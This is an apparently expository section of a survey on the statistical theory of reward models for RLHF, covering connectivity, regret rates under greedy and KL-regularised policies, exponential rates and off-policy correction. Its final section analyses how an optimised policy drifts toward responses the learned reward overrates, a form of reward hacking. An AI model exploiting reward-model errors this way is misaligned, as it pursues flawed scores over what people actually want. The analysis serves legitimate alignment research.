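Developers fit a reward model to train a policy, so regret, the reward the policy loses because the model is imperfect, is what ultimately matters. Getting from excess risk to regret takes three steps. Multiplying the bound by a constant at any step keeps the 1/n rate, but taking a square root slows it back to 1/√n.

The first step uses the excess risk to bound the mean squared error in the reward differences, P(g − g°)². For a convex or well-specified class, this error is at most B times the excess risk, where B = 2/σ′(M) is the curvature constant. At M = 2, an excess risk of 0.001 limits the mean squared error to 0.019 and the root-mean-square error to 0.14.

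### From the compared pairs to other pairs

This squared error is an average over pairs like the ones people compared, but the reward may have to work on different pairs. Luo and colleagues give an example with four responses, where people compare a₁ with a₂ and a₂ with a₃ equally often, but a₃ with a₄ only once in n comparisons. The score of a₄ then depends on a single label, so its error does not shrink as n grows. The excess risk still falls like 1/n, because the pair (a₃, a₄) makes up only 1/n of the data.

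Pukdee and colleagues measure this problem with the connectivity degree. Let Q be the distribution of responses on which the reward has to work. For two candidate rewards s and t with reward differences g_s and g_t, the connectivity degree is

λ = inf over s and t of P(g_s − g_t)² / E Var_Q(s − t | x).

The numerator is the disagreement between the two candidates on the compared pairs. The denominator is the variance of their disagreement across responses from Q to the same prompt. Two independent responses from Q have an expected squared difference of twice this variance, so

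squared error on test pairs ≤ (2/λ) × squared error on compared pairs.

If people compared independent pairs from Q in the first place, λ is 2 and nothing is lost.

For a single prompt with m responses and a uniform Q, λ is m times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian of the comparison graph, where each edge's weight is that pair's share of the comparisons. With 100 responses, comparing all pairs equally often gives λ = 2.02. Comparing every response with one baseline gives 1.01, which doubles the bound. Comparing each response only with the next one in a chain gives 0.001, which makes the bound about 2,000 times larger than comparing all pairs equally often. In the four-response example, λ is about 16/(3n), which cancels the 1/n rate.

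For linear rewards, λ depends on the covariance matrices of the feature differences on compared pairs and on test pairs. It is small if the feature differences vary much more along some direction in the test pairs than in the compared pairs. A richer class can only lower λ, because the infimum is then over more pairs of candidate rewards.

### A local version of Theorem 6.7

Theorem 6.7 of Pukdee and colleagues combines these two steps for a well-specified class. With probability at least 1 − δ and up to a numerical constant, it bounds the squared error on test pairs by

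(1/(λσ′(M)))·[R̂(G) + log(1 + e^M)·√(log(2/δ)/n)],

where R̂(G) is the Rademacher average of G on the observed records. Both terms are of order 1/√n for an ordinary parametric class.

The complexity term is global because one step of the proof bounds the excess risk by the largest gap between average and expected loss over the whole class. The rest of the proof does not depend on that step. It shows that the squared error on test pairs is at most 2B/λ times the excess risk, whatever bound we use for the excess risk. Inserting the bound of Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson gives an error of order

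(1/λ)·[r* + B(M + B)·log(1/δ)/n].

For d features, this is of order B²d/(λn).

For the earlier linear class with WD = M = 2, ten features, 100,000 comparisons and λ = 2, the global argument bounds the expected squared error by 0.24, while the direct calculation for linear rewards gives 0.009. The second figure is for the sampled comparisons, which differ little from new ones when n is so much larger than d. Low connectivity also requires more additional data at the slow rate. If λ falls by a factor of 1,000, restoring the bound takes 1,000 times as many comparisons at the 1/n rate and a million times as many at the 1/√n rate.

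If no candidate equals the true reward, the paper's more general Theorem C.1 adds two terms that do not shrink with n. One is (b/σ′(M))²/λ, where b is the root-mean-square error of the best candidate's preference probabilities. The slope argument from earlier sections removes this term when the class is convex. The other is the best candidate's squared error on the test pairs, which remains for every class.

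A bound on the squared error also gives a bound on accuracy, meaning agreement with the order of the true rewards. A reward can reverse a pair only if its error is at least as large as the true difference. By Markov's inequality, for every k > 0,

accuracy ≥ Pr(true difference is at least k in size) − (squared error on test pairs)/k².

If 90% of test pairs differ by at least 0.5 and the squared error is 0.009, the accuracy is at least 86%.

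### Connectivity in experiments

Pukdee and colleagues tested the role of connectivity on synthetic data by keeping the true reward fixed and varying how they sampled the losing response. They drew it with probability proportional to exp(α × reward), with α between −16 and 16. The estimated connectivity peaked at about 4.0 near α = −0.5, and fell to 0.03 at α = −16 and 0.006 at α = 16. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but was not always good when connectivity was high. This is consistent with connectivity being a worst-case quantity, since the candidate rewards that are hard to tell apart may not include the true one. The estimates come from training two networks to minimize the ratio, so they can be too high if training does not reach the minimum.

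Pukdee and colleagues also tested four public preference datasets. They trained a linear reward head on 10,000 comparisons from each, using frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They evaluated all four heads on the same UltraFeedback test set, which a stronger reward model had relabelled.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
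| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF have the lowest connectivity and the lowest accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to the two datasets' focus on safety, whereas UltraFeedback covers general instructions. SHP has the highest connectivity but not the highest accuracy, which they attribute to its smaller margins.

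This is weak evidence for the theory. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of connectivity and margin, and PKU-SafeRLHF does at least as well as HH-RLHF with a quarter of the connectivity. The accuracy theorem also uses the true margins on the test pairs, which are the same for all four heads, whereas the table reports learned margins, which depend partly on how much training inflated the weights. The datasets may also reflect different preferences, which would lower accuracy even with perfect coverage.

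The connectivity values are also hard to interpret on their own. For this experiment the paper divides by the squared disagreement on the test pairs themselves, so matching distributions should give exactly 1. UltraFeedback scores 0.0009 on its own test set, and the paper does not explain why. Sampling noise is probably only part of the reason, since estimating the training covariance of 4,096 Gaussian features from 10,000 comparisons would lower the value only from 1 to about 0.13. Until this is explained, the values can be used at most to rank datasets. Inserting them into the bound would multiply the error by about 1,100 even for the matching dataset.

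### Regret of the top-scored response

The third step depends on how the policy uses the reward. Suppose first that the policy always chooses the response with the highest learned reward. Let s° be the true reward, ŝ the learned one, and h = ŝ − s° the error. For a given prompt x, let a* be the response with the highest true reward and â the policy's choice. The regret is s°(x,a*) − s°(x,â). Since ŝ(x,â) ≥ ŝ(x,a*), this is at most h(x,â) − h(x,a*).

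Luo and colleagues measure the reward error by

e = E Σ h(x,a)², with the sum over all responses,

after shifting both rewards so that they sum to zero for each prompt. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, h(x,â) − h(x,a*) is at most √2 times the root of the sum. Averaging over prompts gives

regret ≤ √(2e).

So a squared error of order 1/n guarantees only a regret of order 1/√n. No better exponent is possible without further assumptions. Suppose that every prompt has two responses whose true scores differ by √(2e), and the learned scores are almost equal but in the wrong order. The squared error is then e, and the regret is √(2e).

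The regret bound improves if the best response rarely leads the runner-up by only a small margin. Luo and colleagues use the low-noise condition from earlier, under which the share of prompts where this lead is at most t is of order t^(α/(1−α)), with α between 0 and 1. Their Theorem 2.5 then gives a regret of order e^(1/(3−2α)), compared with e^(1/3) in their Corollary 2.6, which doesn't need the condition. But the Cauchy–Schwarz argument already gives e^(1/2) with no condition, so Theorem 2.5 improves on it only if α is above ½.

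The proof is loose on prompts where the regret is large. It splits the prompts at a threshold η and treats every wrong choice above the threshold as if its regret were the maximum possible reward. By Markov's inequality, the fraction of prompts with such choices is of order e/η², so the bound contains the term e/η². We can tighten the bound because the regret on a prompt never exceeds T = √(2Σh²).

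1. If the regret on a prompt exceeds η, then T exceeds η too, so the regret is at most T ≤ T²/η. Averaged over prompts, this contributes at most 2e/η.
2. If the regret is positive but at most η, the best response leads the runner-up by at most η. This happens on a share of prompts of order η^(α/(1−α)), so the contribution is of order η^(1/(1−α)).
3. Setting η = e^((1−α)/(2−α)) balances the two contributions, and the regret is of order e^(1/(2−α)).

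Audibert and Tsybakov found this exponent in 2007 for classifiers built from estimated probabilities. It is never worse than either of the other two. The table uses e = 0.001 and omits constants.

| α | Theorem 2.5, e^(1/(3−2α)) | Cauchy–Schwarz, e^(1/2) | Improved proof, e^(1/(2−α)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 0.5 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| 0.75 | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| approaching 1 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.001 |

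The improvements at each step compound. In the earlier deep-network example with a million comparisons, the global analysis gave an error of 0.1 and the localised one gave 0.01. Without a low-noise condition, the published exponent turns the global error into a regret of 0.46, whereas the Cauchy–Schwarz argument turns the localised error into a regret of 0.1. With α = ½ and the improved exponent, the localised error gives a regret of 0.05.

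Two features of this analysis limit its use for language models. The error e is a sum over responses, so with K possible responses it is K times the average squared error. Even if people compare all pairs equally often, e can be (K − 1)/2 times the squared error on compared pairs. The low-noise condition is also implausible when a prompt has many nearly equivalent answers. If the best answer always has a paraphrase of almost the same quality, its lead over the runner-up is close to zero on every prompt, and α is 0. Treating equivalent answers as one response would avoid this, but the proof would then need a definition of equivalence.

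### Why a KL penalty can keep the fast rate

The square root arises because a tiny change in the scores can move all of a greedy policy's probability from one response to another. Under a KL penalty, the probabilities change smoothly with the scores. Let

J(π) = E s°(x,a) − β·E KL(π‖π_ref),

where a is a response from π and β is the weight of the penalty. Substituting the earlier formula for the best policy, π° ∝ π_ref·exp(s°/β), into J gives

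J(π°) − J(π) = β·E KL(π‖π°),

an identity that Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, use to compare reward modelling with DPO.

Now let π be the best policy for the learned reward ŝ. To find its regret, we move the reward gradually from s° to s° + h and follow the best policy π_t for the reward s° + th. The derivative of KL(π_t‖π°) with respect to t is t·Var(h)/β², where the variance is over responses from π_t. It is zero at t = 0, so a small error has no first-order effect. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives

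regret = (1/(2β))·E Var(ŝ − s° | x),

with the variance taken under the best policy for some weighted average of the two rewards. The regret is therefore quadratic in the reward error, and a squared error of order 1/n gives a regret of order 1/n. Because the formula contains a variance, errors that depend only on the prompt have no effect.

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves the fast rate using a formula of this kind, with 1/β in place of 1/(2β). Earlier analyses of the same objective bounded the regret by the average size of the error, then applied the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gave a rate of 1/√n.

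Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, their true scores differ by 0.05, and their learned scores differ by 0.05 in the wrong direction. A greedy policy has a regret of 0.05. With β = 1, the regularised regret is about 0.00125. Halving both score differences halves the greedy regret but divides the regularised regret by four.

The fast rate is relative to an easier target, because J excludes the reward lost to the penalty. If the reference policy produces the best response once in 1,000 attempts and β = 0.1, the average true reward of π° can be up to 0.69 below that of the best response, and more comparisons do not reduce this loss.

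The factor 1/β matters as well. If the variance of the error is 0.001, the regret is 0.005 at β = 0.1 but 0.05 at β = 0.01, which is no better than the greedy bound. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, locate the transition for a finite problem in which the learner observes noisy rewards instead of comparisons. Let S be the number of prompts, A the number of responses to each, and C the largest ratio of π° to π_ref. Up to logarithms, the best achievable regret is of order

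SAC/(βn) if β is above √(SAC/n), and √(SAC/n) otherwise.

With SAC = 200 and n = 20,000, the threshold is β = 0.1. At β = 0.5 the regret is of order 0.02, and at any β below 0.1 it is of order 0.1. With a penalty of β = 0.01, reaching the fast regime would take two million observations. The algorithm is pessimistic, meaning it lowers each response's estimated reward by an amount that depends on how rarely the response appears in the data.

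### Coverage under the KL penalty

The variance in the regret formula is over responses from a policy close to the optimised one, but the compared responses usually come from the reference policy. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the optimised policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most exp(1/β). *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* uses this limit to prove the fast rate without pessimism, for both Bradley–Terry and general preference models. According to Ji and colleagues, this introduces a factor of exp(1/β)/β into the bound, which is about 220,000 at β = 0.1.

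Zhao and colleagues reduce this cost by collecting comparisons in two stages. The first stage uses responses from the reference policy and continues until the reward error is at most of order β on every response. An intermediate policy trained on this reward then differs from the relevant policies by a bounded factor (e⁴ in their analysis). The second stage collects comparisons on responses from the intermediate policy and fits the reward again to all the data. For a class with N candidates, rewards between 0 and M, and a target regret of ε, the two stages need a number of comparisons of order

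D²e^M·log N/β² and e^M·log N/(βε).

The coverage coefficient D² is the ratio of the largest squared error on any single response, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, to the average variance of the error under the reference policy. It appears only in the first stage, so it does not multiply 1/ε. The factor e^M again comes from the flat ends of the logistic loss.

A lower bound in the same paper shows that some problems require at least the smaller of log N/(βε) and log N/ε² comparisons, up to a constant. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, these are 10,000·log N and 1,000,000·log N, so the number of comparisons needed could fall by a factor of 100.

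All these results treat a response as a single decision. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) studies problems with a sequence of decisions. It notes that existing fast-rate proofs use backward induction, which solves the last decision first, and do not carry over to Q-learning.

### Exponential rates with fixed gaps

Regret can fall faster than 1/n if the number of prompts and responses is finite and every prompt has a unique best response. Once the reward error is below half the smallest gap in reward between the best and second-best responses to any prompt, the greedy policy always picks the best response and has zero regret. Regret remains only when unusually misleading data keep the error above that threshold.

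When the rewards of two responses differ by 0.5, people prefer the better one with probability 0.62. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the majority of n labels favours the wrong response is at most 0.05 for n = 100 and about 10^(−13) for n = 1,000. If the rewards differ by only 0.05, the bound is still about 0.04 with 10,000 labels.

Chen and Tan (2026), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, prove such a result for linear rewards. Their algorithm converts the observed win rate of each compared pair into log-odds, after clipping extreme values. To estimate the difference between any two responses, it combines the log-odds with weights that make the variance as small as possible. For large enough n, the expected regret is at most exp(−n/(cH)), where c depends only on the bound on the rewards and

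H = max γ/(gap)²,

with the maximum over all prompts and all responses except the best. Here γ measures how much variance the available comparisons leave in the estimated difference between a response and the best one. If half the comparisons are between a₁ and a₂ and half between a₂ and a₃, and the features allow no other route, γ for a₁ and a₃ is 1/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 4. A lower bound has the same form, so H determines the exponent up to a constant.

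The exponential bound is consistent with the slower rates because it holds for one fixed problem as n grows. If the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the rate is again 1/√n, as with the two length rewards. Chen and Tan prove a worst-case bound of that order for the same algorithm. Because of the maximum in H, a small gap on a single prompt also slows the guaranteed rate for the whole problem. A chatbot's open-ended prompts are unlikely to have any useful minimum gap.

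Coverage is also necessary here. If the feature difference between two responses is not a combination of the feature differences in the comparison data, the data cannot determine which response is better. Chen and Tan prove that, in this case, there are two reward functions such that no algorithm's regret goes to zero under both.

### Where an optimised policy goes

Every bound so far starts from an average error on the collected pairs, but training a policy moves it towards responses with high learned scores, including those scored high by mistake. Suppose that one in 10,000 responses from the reference policy contains a flaw. Flawed responses have a true reward of −1 and a learned reward of +1, and all other responses have 0 for both. The mean squared error on pairs from the reference policy is 0.0008, and the excess risk is only 0.00009. Yet the best policy for the learned reward at β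 = 0.1 produces flawed responses 69% of the time, for an average true reward of −0.69. At β = 0.2, the best policy produces them 1.5% of the time.

Ten thousand comparisons would contain about two pairs with a flawed response, so the problem would not be visible in the training loss or the held-out loss. Far more comparisons would correct the error if the class contains the true reward, but otherwise it can persist even with unlimited data. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when the class does not contain the true reward, the best candidate on the initial policy's pairs is generally not the best one on the optimised policy's pairs.

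They propose to correct this by weighting. Each comparison receives the weight

w = [π(a|x)·π(a′|x)] / [π₁(a|x)·π₁(a′|x)],

where π₁ is the policy that produced the responses and π is the current one. The weighted average loss then estimates the loss on the current policy's pairs without new labels. If no weight exceeds W, their Theorem 1 bounds the excess risk on those pairs by

4W·R(G) + W·ℓ_max·√(2 log(2/δ)/n),

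where ℓ_max is the largest possible loss.

This bound is global, but the local argument also applies. The variance of a weighted loss difference is at most W times the squared distance on the current policy's pairs. If the class is convex or well specified, the variance constant therefore rises from B to WB, and the excess risk for d features is of order WBd/n.

The rate is fast again, but W can be very large because it involves both responses. If the current policy is ten times as likely as the initial one to produce each response, the weight is 100. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the general upper bound on W is e^20, or about 500 million. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model only after every few policy updates, and they report better policies than standard RLHF and DPO on a summarisation task and a chatbot task. They note that the correction does not guarantee convergence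 to the best policy.

The alternative is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses. Shi and colleagues show that, even with unlimited data, a version of DPO that samples new pairs during training can find a better policy than two-stage RLHF. This happens in some problems where the reward class does not contain the true reward and the policy class does not contain the optimal policy. In Zhao and colleagues' analysis, one new round of comparisons is enough, but only because the first round has already limited the largest error on any response, which a small average error does not guarantee.
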